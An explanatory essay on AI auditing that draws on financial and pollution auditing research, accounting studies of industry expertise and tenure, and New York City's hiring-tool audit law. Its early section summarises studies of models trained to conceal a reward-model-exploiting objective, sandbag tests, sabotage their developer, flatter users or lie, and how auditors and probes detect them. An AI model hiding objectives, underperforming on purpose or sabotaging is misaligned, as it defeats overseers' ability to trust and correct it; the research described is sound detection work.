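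Back-checks would also be harder in AI. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they might reasonably disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework. A regulator could more easily back-check narrow results, such as a hiring tool's selection rates.

Duflo and colleagues also note a drawback of assigning auditors at random. Where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting, it may be better to assign them for more than a year. A pollution auditor can do the job in about three days a year, but an AI auditor who has to learn how a hospital ward works needs longer, and frequent rotation would waste much of that learning.

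### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested auditors of language models with games in which one group trains a model to have a fault, and people who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Marks and colleagues describe the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training, even where those ratings were wrong. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

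Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access seems to have made the difference. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite the game as a case where auditors with the model's training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) succeeded, while a team that could only send the model messages and read its replies through an API failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into recognisable concepts.

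This is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access, and it may simply have been less skilled or less lucky. It also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered. The training data may also have been unusually helpful. The faults of a real product seldom come with a written description, but this data included invented documents describing the reward model's flaws, which a team could find and read.

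#### Replays with AI auditors

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after their first attempt. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. In one attempt, tools for examining the model's internals led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by testing the model.

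The internal tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning, which fits the result of the human game. But the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may be inflated. The agents also sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested AI auditors on a much wider set of models and reached a different conclusion about access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could then make ten guesses about the model's behaviour.

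With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. The tool used another AI model to write many varied text openings, had the audited model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that examined or altered the internals helped on the models easiest to audit, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

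The agent often had good evidence but misused it. It ignored a plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was offered one. When summaries directly described one model's enthusiasm growing over a conversation, the agent mistook the enthusiasm for flattery and missed the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and a stronger one might do better. But human auditors with more access can also fail to recognise what is odd in what they see.

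#### Games with harmless models

Every model in the original game and in AuditBench had something wrong with it, so a suspicious auditor had an advantage, as it would under DeAngelo's formula. AuditBench increased this advantage by allowing ten guesses, nine of which could be wrong without affecting the score, whereas an auditor who made nine false accusations about a real product would soon lose work.

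Later games also included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. With up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly, still fewer than guessing would get right on average.

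Auditing was more successful in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). One person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Together, the games suggest that auditors can find an unconcealed fault fairly reliably but may do badly when someone has worked to conceal it. The games involved too few models and teams to establish a dependable success rate for either case.

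### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor who can't get access to a model's internals could make up for it with something else. In their study, which they published in November 2026, they varied three resources together:

- **Access** ranges from the model's final answer alone, through the numerical scores behind the answer, to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.
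- **Data** means the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, or the number of its replies available for study.
- **Compute** means the auditor's computing capacity, which they measured by the size of the auditor's own model.

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network called a probe. It takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. The procedure has seven steps:

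1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as the difference in a model's treatment of two groups.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error in its estimate.
3. Design a probe and prepare examples with known answers from which it can learn.
4. Decide which resources to vary and by how much.
5. Train and test a probe at every combination of those resources.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
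7. Draw level curves through the combinations that give equally good audits.

A level curve connects the mixes of resources that give the same quality of audit, just as a contour line on a map connects points at the same height. For example, if 20 queries with access to hidden layers give the same error as 80 queries without it, both combinations lie on one curve, and an auditor could accept the extra queries instead of the access. If adding a resource never moves the auditor to a better curve, that resource is useless for the audit, at least for the probes that the researchers tried.

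#### Fairness

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, each of which sorted cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate the gap between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. Data and compute affected its accuracy most. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

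This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see. Collecting more answers therefore measures the gap more directly than studying the inside of the model. Suppose a model approves half of each group. If an auditor compares two applicants from each group, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of 50 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error is 10 points.

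#### Manipulated answers

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that led to the opposite prediction. The probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

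A probe given only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's numerical score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the original question that later layers lose. More data helped only up to about 100 queries.

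#### Lies

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models and a collection of their replies. Some replies were lies that the models told because their instructions asked them to deceive. The same scoring scale gave these average results:

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No access to hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

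On average, auditors did slightly better with 100 replies and one hidden layer than with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could have provided most of the benefit by showing an auditor one layer. Results varied a good deal, however. For the model from Mistral, a French company, deeper layers continued to help, and extra data could make up for having no layers.

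More access did not always help with unfamiliar lies. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. For one new type, in which a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure, scores fell when the probe had access to hidden layers. More data often lowered scores too. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have become too specialised in one kind of lie. An experienced human auditor could presumably have the same trouble with a new industry.

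The differences between tasks matter more than the exact numbers. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark. The charts of level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the probes look a little better than an auditor with one attempt could expect. Larger systems may have quite different curves.

### The dispute over black-box access

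Before these experiments, in 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers. With white-box access, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's internal workings and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code and data beyond the model itself.

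Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They pointed out that it protects trade secrets, costs less and lets auditors use the same test on very different systems. It also produces evidence that clearly comes from the system, since the auditor has seen its answers. They accepted that this access isn't always enough, since it can't reveal, for instance, what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

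The new results show that black-box access with plenty of queries is nearly as good as any other kind of access for measuring a fairness gap, so Casper and colleagues' title is too sweeping if it covers every audit. But black-box access was useless for catching manipulated answers when the auditor saw only the final prediction. In the lie-detection task, an auditor needed a little access to the model's internals but gained almost nothing from more. The AuditBench results also count against a simple preference for white-box tools, since the agent did best without them.

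The fairness result, however, assumes that the developer is honest. Goyal and colleagues' probes received the classifiers' genuine answers, but a developer that recognised the auditor's queries could give fair answers to the auditor and unfair ones to everyone else. The auditor would then have a precise estimate of the wrong gap. The manipulation task shows how hard it is to notice such a substitution from outside. An auditor with only black-box access should therefore have some independent reason to believe that the answers come from the system customers use. This also qualifies Cen and Alur's point that black-box evidence can clearly be attributed to the system.

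Greater access can also make auditors less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators embedded in a company, who see a great deal, with a larger number of outside auditors, who are freer but see less. Companies that admit investigators can also set the conditions, as OpenAI did for the outside review of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The level curves at least give the two sides a basis for negotiating. If a company refuses to show an auditor its model's internals, the auditor can ask for more queries instead, if more queries would help in that kind of audit.

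### Knowledge of the workplace

None of these three experiments varied what the auditor knew about the work surrounding the system. The pollution auditors had the same training under both sets of rules. The teams in the auditing game had different access to a model that nobody was using for work. Goyal and colleagues' probes used no information about any workplace, and their classifiers made predictions about invented people.

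A few researchers have varied the background material that an AI auditor receives. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real uses of a model. The agent's tests became harder to tell from real use, with the average score on this measure rising from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the audited models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares AI auditors given transcripts, a real codebase or no background material, and reports that the context can affect the behaviour they draw out.

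This is closer to workflow knowledge, but it is still knowledge of software. The code from the invented claims office would probably include the form that clerks use when they overturn a flag, but it wouldn't show that the form takes 20 minutes to fill in.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving two groups of auditors the same access, pay and time, but having only one group spend its first few days watching the clerks. They could then count the faults and false alarms each group reported. This would be difficult because they would need a workplace whose faults they already knew.

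The AI experiments avoided this difficulty because the researchers had planted the fault, calculated the true fairness gap or labelled the lies beforehand. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution again. An auditor in the claims office has only the clerks' decisions to check the tool against, and collecting more of them would not show how often the tool is right.

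## Accounting and consultancy studies on how well outsiders know the client

Accounting researchers have run experiments close to the one missing in AI. Large audit firms organize their staff by industry, so a researcher can give the same file, containing a planted error, to two equally experienced auditors, one who knows banks and one who knows hospitals, and see who finds the error. The files concern accounts rather than AI, but these experiments separate knowledge of the client's business from general auditing skill.

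### Auditors outside their own industry

*Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) tested how well auditors caught errors when one person reviews another's work. In an audit firm, a senior typically checks the detailed work and a manager then checks it again. The study distinguished mechanical errors (slips in the paperwork, such as a wrong total) from conceptual errors (faulty reasoning).

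When auditors worked within their own industry, seniors caught more of the mechanical errors and managers caught more of the conceptual ones, so the two ranks complemented each other. Outside their own industry, the auditors were not effective at finding errors, and working in teams did not make up for this. Real teams found fewer errors of both kinds than seniors and managers who worked alone and had their findings pooled. A second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer knows what to look for. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar problem in AI auditors that share a model with the client.

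Hammersley (2006), in *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*, studied how auditors miss errors that leave several clues, each harmless on its own and alarming only in combination. Hammersley planted one such error and gave auditors either all of the clues or only some. All of the auditors were specialists, but only some specialised in the client's industry. Those who did could work out the problem from some of the clues, rated the risk higher and proposed tests that would have found the error. The others did not see what the clues meant even when they had all of them.

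When given part of the pattern, the mismatched specialists also raised their estimate of the risk, but they had only a vague idea of what the problem might be, and the tests they proposed didn't target it. An auditor in this position may do more work, charge for it, and still miss the error.

In a hypothetical AI equivalent, a bank uses an AI tool to flag suspicious payments, and staff decide whether to block them. An auditor learns that staff block fewer payments in the evening, that they close evening alerts in four seconds on average, and that the evening shift shares one login. Each fact has an ordinary explanation on its own. Someone who had worked there might guess at once that one person clears the whole queue before going home.

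Ignorance of the industry also affects how auditors plan. Taylor (2000), in *The Effects of Industry Specialization on Auditors' Inherent Risk Assessments*, asked banking specialists and equally experienced auditors from other fields to rate the inherent risk of an imaginary bank's loans and of its property and equipment. The property and equipment served as a comparison because they are much like those of any other business. Minutti-Meza (2010), in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, cites Taylor's experiment as evidence that industry knowledge improves auditors' risk assessments, which determine the amount of testing under the audit risk model. A 2004 experiment by Kin-Yew Low also found that industry knowledge changes which tests auditors choose and how they divide their hours.

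#### When knowledge makes auditors less suspicious

*What do industry-specialist auditors know?* (Solomon, Shields and Whittington, 1999) compared auditors' knowledge of different industries and found that the specialists' advantage lay chiefly in knowing the innocent reasons why a figure might look odd. This knowledge should reduce false alarms, which DeAngelo's formula ignores. For example, a hospital's income may jump in one month because an insurer finally paid its arrears, and an auditor who knows this will not spend a week investigating it.

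Knowing an industry well can also make an auditor less likely to find a fault, even when nobody has paid or pressured them to overlook it, because someone who can think of many innocent explanations may accept one too soon. *Encouraging Professional Skepticism in the Industry Specialization Era* (2017) reports an experiment in which industry specialisation made auditors less sceptical in some respects when nothing openly suggested trouble. The specialists could explain away unusual figures and were confident that they could.

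Experience in a variety of industries seems to help auditors. According to *Auditor Industry Range and Professional Skepticism*, auditors who have worked in many industries are more likely to require clients to correct their accounts than auditors with narrow experience. The difference is larger for complex clients and for industry specialists. The best auditor of a hospital's AI tool may therefore be someone who knows hospitals well and has also audited other industries, such as airlines.

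Montclair State University's *Rethinking Audit Expertise in an Interconnected Economy* summarises research, co-authored by Yaou Zhou of the university's business school, on American companies from 2000 to 2019. Auditors with experience in industries linked to the client's through supply chains tended to do better audits, with fewer signs of manipulated earnings and fewer later corrections. In some cases this experience could substitute for specialising in the client's own industry. An auditor of an insurer's claims tool might likewise learn a good deal from having worked with the garages and clinics that bill the insurer.

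### The same question in company records

Auditors in an experiment know they are in a study, and the stakes are low. To see whether industry knowledge matters in real audits, researchers use companies' published accounts. They can't directly see how good an audit was or what the auditor knew, so they first have to find ways to measure both.

Researchers mostly measure audit quality by discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet passed through its bank account, such as sales that customers still owe for. A statistical model predicts a company's accruals from figures such as its sales and assets. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is called "discretionary", and a large one, positive or negative, may mean that managers manipulated the figures. Researchers measure an audit firm's knowledge of an industry by its market share. They call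 the firm a specialist if its clients make up the largest share of the industry, often by a clear margin over the next firm.

Specialists looked better on these measures. Balsam, Krishnan and Yang (2003) and Reichelt and Wang (2010) found smaller discretionary accruals at specialists' clients. Reichelt and Wang also found that audit firms that were specialists in their own city were more likely to give clients an unwelcome going-concern opinion, a warning that the client may not survive the year.

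Minutti-Meza suspected that the difference came from the clients. Specialists tend to have large, profitable clients, and those companies have steadier accruals whoever audits them. The usual studies adjusted for size and profit but assumed that their effects were linear, which they are not. Minutti-Meza first reproduced the usual result with 75,188 yearly accounts of American companies from 1988 to 2008. Then, for each specialist's client, he looked for a non-specialist's client of similar size in the same industry, choosing the one whose share price had moved most similarly. This gave up to 5,479 pairs.

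| Comparison | How much smaller discretionary accruals were at specialists' clients |
|---|---|
| All clients, simple averages | about 2% of assets |
| All clients, with the usual adjustments | 0.26% to 0.37% |
| Matched pairs | no significant difference |
| All clients, with auditors assigned at random by computer | 0.25% on average |

The study in the last row does the most to undermine the claim that industry specialists do better audits. Minutti-Meza randomly assigned the companies to five imaginary auditors and called an auditor a specialist if it received enough of an industry's largest companies. In 97.4% of 1,000 trials, the imaginary specialists appeared to do better audits than the others, by nearly as much as real specialists did.

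He also used a natural experiment. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after its indictment over the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. Among 393 of these clients, moving to or from a specialist made no detectable difference to the accounts. However, some of the new firms hired Andersen's staff and sent them back to the same clients, so changing firms did not always change the people doing the audit.

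#### Does this overturn the experiments?

Minutti-Meza (2013) concludes that the usual methods can't separate the effects of an auditor's expertise from those of the client's characteristics, and cautions that industry knowledge may still matter.

The caution is warranted because an audit firm with a small share of the market might know an industry well from auditing private companies in it or hiring people who used to work in it. Researchers also disagree on which auditors are specialists. *The validity of auditor industry specialization measures* (Audousset-Coulier, Jeny and Jiang, 2016) compared 30 measures of specialization and found that they classified auditors inconsistently.

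The measures of audit quality also miss many errors. In a test that Minutti-Meza cites, a researcher inflated companies' revenue and expenses by 1%, and a standard accruals model detected the change in only 11.6% of samples. A newer measure based on revenue, which Minutti-Meza also used, detected it in 23.6%. Measures like these could easily miss a real improvement in audits. The random simulation is also flawed because real specialists had audited many of the large companies it assigned, so its results may partly reflect their good work.

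Still, the records give little support to the claim that hiring an industry's market leader gets a client a much better audit. The experiments measured what individual auditors knew, while the records measured how much business their employers had. The difference matters to buyers of AI audits because a consultancy with forty hospital clients may send someone with no experience of hospitals.

More recent studies mostly favour industry knowledge, but have some of the same weaknesses. Danelski (2024), in *Industry Experience Pays Off in Corporate Audits*, describes an analysis of about 32,000 audits in India. Auditors with experience of the client's industry saved their clients money and gave a better picture of their finances, while unusually cheap audits were associated with poorer work and higher costs later. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* (2025)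 reports better audits in offices where partners had more opportunity to share industry knowledge. This second result is encouraging because it concerns how knowledge reaches the people doing the work. In both studies, however, clients choose their auditors, and well-run companies may choose better ones.

### How long it takes to learn a client

Even an auditor who knows the industry has to learn how a particular company works. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds found in 2002 that American companies had lower-quality accounts when their audit firm had been with them for only two or three years than when it had been with them for four to eight. Quality was no lower when the firm had stayed for nine years or more.

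In 2004, Carcello and Nagy compared companies that the American authorities had cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's time with a client, and they found no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship.

New auditors may miss fraud because they don't know the client, but fraud and a new auditor can occur together for other reasons. A company planning a fraud has a reason to replace an auditor who knows its books. Careful audit firms drop clients they distrust, and those clients must then find a new auditor. Both studies also depend on problems that someone eventually noticed.

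The opposite worry is that a long-serving auditor stops looking for errors. Singer and Zhang found in 2018 that the longer an audit firm had been with a client, the longer it took for errors in the accounts to come to light. A long-serving auditor who finds a mistake may have to admit to approving it in earlier years, a problem a new auditor doesn't have.

These findings can all be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor's chance of finding a fault is 0.40 in the first year, 0.70 in the sixth and 0.72 in the tenth, while the chance of reporting a fault once found is 0.90, 0.78 and 0.65. Audit quality, the product of the two, rises from 0.36 to 0.55 and then falls to 0.47. The best time to change auditors depends on how quickly they learn the client's work and how quickly they grow too comfortable with the client to report faults, and either rate may differ in AI auditing.

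Regulators have compromised in different ways on how long auditors may keep a client. The European Union generally makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years, though member states may allow longer. The United States lets a company keep the same firm indefinitely but requires a new lead partner every five years. Italy has made companies change firms since 1975, and in 2015 Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio found that accounts there were worse in the first three years after a change than later. The new auditors also charged less, even though they worked more hours.

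The American compromise looks attractive for AI audits because the firm keeps its notes and junior staff while a new person makes the judgement. But the firm needs a second person who can do the job, and a small AI auditing firm may have only one partner who understands hospitals.

### Advice sold to audit clients

An audit firm could also learn about a client by consulting for it. The argument for allowing this is that consultants who have helped reorganise a company's billing department know how bills are really produced and can tell their firm's auditors, which accounting researchers call a knowledge spillover. The argument against it is that consulting can pay better than auditing, and a firm that upsets the client may lose both fees. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services to the company.

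Enron's auditor also sold it consulting, but research has not settled whether selling other services to a client weakens the audit. In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services had larger discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment. A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew showed that this result depended on the measure of accruals. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz looked instead at later corrections to companies' accounts. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, while those that bought a miscellaneous group of other services had more.

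The most direct evidence on the trade-off between knowledge and independence comes from Lim and Tan (2008). According to Minutti-Meza, they found no overall difference in discretionary accruals between clients of specialists and clients of other auditors, but the accruals of specialists' clients grew as those clients bought more services besides the audit. This suggests that selling advice most harmed the audits of the most knowledgeable auditors, although the measures are the same rough ones as before.

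The type of advice plausibly matters. A tax adviser has to learn how a company earns its money but usually doesn't change its systems. A consultant who installs a new system also learns a lot, but mostly about how the system is supposed to work, and then has a motive to believe that it works that way. Safety researchers would call this knowledge of work as imagined. It is probably the less useful kind, and gaining it this way makes the auditor less independent.

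The law now mostly follows this distinction. Since Enron, American auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit, but they may still give tax advice if the board's audit committee approves. The European Union also caps an auditor's income from permitted non-audit services at 70% of its audit fees, averaged over three years. British regulators asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from their consulting businesses by 2024.

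*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, would borrow most of these safeguards, including limits on auditors' other services, public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Auditors would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Like the Illinois competence rule, this requirement suits audits of developers better than audits of banks or clinics.

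### How the profession learns a client's work

The International Standards on Auditing, which most countries outside the United States use in some form, include rules on how auditors should gain an understanding of a client (ISA 315) and how they should use an expert when they don't understand something themselves (ISA 620).

Under ISA 315, the auditor must understand the organisation, its industry, its business model and its internal controls before deciding what to test. This includes learning how transactions begin, how staff and computers process them, and how they end up in the accounts. For the controls that matter most, the auditor must judge whether each one would work as designed and establish that it exists. Asking the staff is not enough, so the auditor must also watch the control in operation, inspect documents or follow a transaction through the system.

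In a walk-through, the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, such as a sale from the customer's order through the warehouse and the invoice to the ledger. The American standards advise auditors to use the same documents and computer systems as the staff, and to ask probing questions at the points where important steps occur. A good question is what the employee does when a form is wrong, since the manual usually covers only correct forms.

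#### A walk-through in the invented claims office

The auditor of the claims office read the log and missed the 20 minutes that clerks needed to overturn a flag. A walk-through could have gone as follows:

1. **Choose the claims.** The auditor picks several from the incoming post instead of from the log of flags, so that some of them will be claims the tool doesn't flag.
2. **Follow the data in.** Someone types each claim into the system. The auditor watches which details they leave out, and what the tool does with a blank field.
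3. **Record the tool's settings.** These include the version, the score above which it flags a claim, and who can change that score.
4. **Sit with the clerk.** The auditor notes what appears on the screen, whether the flag comes up before the claim itself, and how much of the claim the clerk reads.
5. **Ask the clerk to disagree.** On a test copy, the clerk overturns a flag while the auditor times it. The justification form appears, and so do the 20 minutes.
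6. **Follow the decision out.** The auditor reads the letter to the customer, finds out how to appeal, and checks whether a successful appeal ever corrects the record of the original decision.
7. **Come back at a bad time.** The auditor repeats the fourth and fifth steps on a Monday morning, or with a clerk who started last week.

None of this requires an opinion about the tool's accuracy. Suppose each clerk handles 60 flags in an eight-hour day. If a quarter of the flags were wrong, a conscientious clerk would spend five hours writing justifications for 15 of them, at 20 minutes each. If 40% were wrong, as in the example, the 24 justifications would take all eight hours. The auditor can therefore tell that clerks would not correct a tool with many errors, even before finding out whether this tool has many. An agreement rate of 95% is therefore no reassurance that the tool is accurate.

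A walk-through shows how a few claims were processed, but that is too few to give an error rate. For that, the auditor still needs the second team that reviews claims without seeing the flags. The clerk also knows that the auditor is watching and may read more carefully than usual. Being watched has fairly little effect on how long an unpopular form takes, though, because the clerk can't shorten the form.

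#### Borrowing someone else's knowledge

If an audit requires expertise outside accounting, ISA 620 requires the auditor to consider hiring an expert, such as a valuer or an engineer. The auditor must check that the expert is competent and objective, agree on the scope of the work, and assess whether the conclusions and the assumptions behind them are reasonable. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion. The standard also distinguishes the auditor's expert from one who works for the client, because the client's expert may be excellent but still have a reason to defend the client, as a hospital's radiologist might when an auditor examines the hospital's software.

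AI auditors could also bring in a specialist, such as a nurse or loan officer from another organization, but they would need to know enough to use the advice. Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, studied what auditors do when a specialist attaches caveats to a valuation. Auditors who found the client less credible made good use of the caveats, while those who found the client more credible discounted them and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable. Similarly, a nurse might warn an AI auditor that a tool's accuracy figure means little on a short-staffed ward, but an auditor who trusts the hospital's managers too readily could disregard the warning.

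Something similar happens when auditors use tests that others developed. Auditors increasingly use automated tests to search a client's data for anomalies, and they often inherit these tests from a predecessor. NC State University (2025) describes research by Joe Brazel and colleagues, which found that auditors followed up fewer of the warnings from tests they had not helped to develop. AI auditors who run a standard set of fairness or security tests are nearly always using tests that someone else developed.

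### Consultants

Andrew Sturdy and colleagues observed consultants and clients working together on projects. In their 2009 book *Management Consultancy*, they argue that the line between insiders and outsiders is much less clear than is assumed in the common complaint that consultants do not understand the client. Many managers who hire consultants used to be consultants. Some consultants have worked with a client for years and know its industry better than the newly arrived manager who is supposed to supervise them. On a joint project, an employee from another department may know the work less well than the consultant does.

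This correction is useful, but independence rules aim to keep consultants who are nearly insiders away from audits.

Evidence on whether consultants help is mixed. A 2019 study by Ian Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues covered 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years. The trusts spent an average of about £1.2 million a year each on management consultants, and those that spent more became, if anything, slightly less efficient. The researchers tried to account for the possibility that struggling hospitals hire more consultants, but they couldn't rule it out because consultants weren't randomly assigned to hospitals. In 2022 the same group found that trusts that used consultants tended to use more of them later.

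Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported more favourable evidence about outsiders in 2013, from a randomised trial in large textile plants near Mumbai. An international consulting firm gave all the plants a free month of diagnosis. It then gave a randomly chosen group four months of free help with carrying out the recommendations, and that group's productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the rest. The consultants spent those months in the factories dealing with inventory and broken looms. The trial was small, and it tested the effect of adding this help to a diagnosis, not the effect of how well the consultants knew the plants. It does suggest that outsiders who stay long enough can be useful, but an audit is usually closer to the month of diagnosis.

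In 2025 Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer used Belgian business records to follow firms after they first spent heavily on consultants. Labour productivity rose by 3.6% over five years, partly because the firms employed somewhat fewer people. This doesn't contradict the hospital findings, because private firms can choose consultants whose advice suits them and drop the others.

In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make the broader criticism that governments that hire consultants to do their thinking gradually lose the ability to think for themselves, and eventually can't judge the consultants' work. The British consulting industry replies that governments hire consultants for skills they need only briefly or can't recruit at public-sector salaries. Other critics point out that the causation could run the other way, since a department that has already lost its experts has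 little choice but to hire them. Most of the book's evidence is case studies of failures, which can't show how often consultants fail.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about who will read an audit than as a judgment of consultants. A government that hires a firm to check a system, as Australia hired Deloitte to review its welfare compliance software, needs someone on its own staff who can tell whether the report is thorough. If contractors built the system and other contractors run it, the auditor may also find that no official can explain how the work is done.

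### What carries over to AI

The experiments on mismatched auditors probably apply best to AI auditing. Like Hammersley's mismatched specialists, someone who moves from testing models to auditing a hospital's use of one is skilled but does not know which odd facts belong together. The gap may be even wider in AI auditing. A banking auditor and a hospital auditor both know accounting, and either would find most of a bank's property records familiar, whereas someone trained only in machine learning may find little familiar in a nurse's work.

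There is some evidence from accounting that auditors gain the benefits of industry experience fairly quickly and that further experience then adds less. If this is also true of AI, a few weeks on a ward could be much more useful than none. But the knowledge needed for an AI audit may be more specific to each client. Banks record loans under shared accounting rules, so an auditor who has seen ten banks knows roughly what to expect at the eleventh. Two hospitals can use the same tool differently, with one sending its alerts to a doctor and the other to a screen that nobody watches. An auditor with industry experience would know to ask where the alerts go, but could find out only by visiting.

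An auditor's knowledge of a client also goes out of date. A financial auditor who learns a client's billing process in March can usually still rely on that knowledge in December, but the vendor of an AI tool may have replaced the underlying model twice by then. The staff will have adjusted too, perhaps by trusting the new version more because it writes better. The studies of tenure measure how auditors learn clients that change fairly slowly, so they may overstate the value of long relationships in AI auditing.

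Financial auditors can also check a client's records against outside evidence. If a company reports £3 million in the bank, for example, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. An auditor of the claims office has no comparable outside source for how many refusals were wrong.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The article asks whether regulators have begun to soften the findings for the largest firms, a question nobody could ask without the reports. AI auditors face no comparable inspections. In the review of AI audit methods by Davis and colleagues, more than half of the documents didn't specify what role an auditor should play. Outside auditors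 in aerospace, by contrast, have to complete training in that industry's own quality standard.

Without inspections, clients have trouble telling whether they need an auditor who knows their work. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli (2021), in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, model an audit as a service whose buyer doesn't know how difficult the problem is. They assume that less expert auditors do worse than experts only on difficult problems. In their model, clients pay extra for an expert even when the problem turns out to be simple, and pay more as a difficult problem becomes more likely. A company that thinks its AI tool is straightforward would therefore see little reason to pay for an auditor who knows the work, and its own staff may be the only people who could correct that view.

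## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

AI audits are usually secret, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. Researchers have collected these summaries and interviewed the auditors, and the State Comptroller has checked the city's enforcement. The audits have many faults. Some come from auditors not knowing how recruiters work, and others come from the law itself or from data the auditors couldn't get.

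### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If a tool's score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview counts for 60%, the tool is outside the law.

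An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year, and must tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, mainly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere.

The rules, as quoted in the National Law Review, define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. The employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The law doesn't require the auditor to know anything about statistics, software or hiring.

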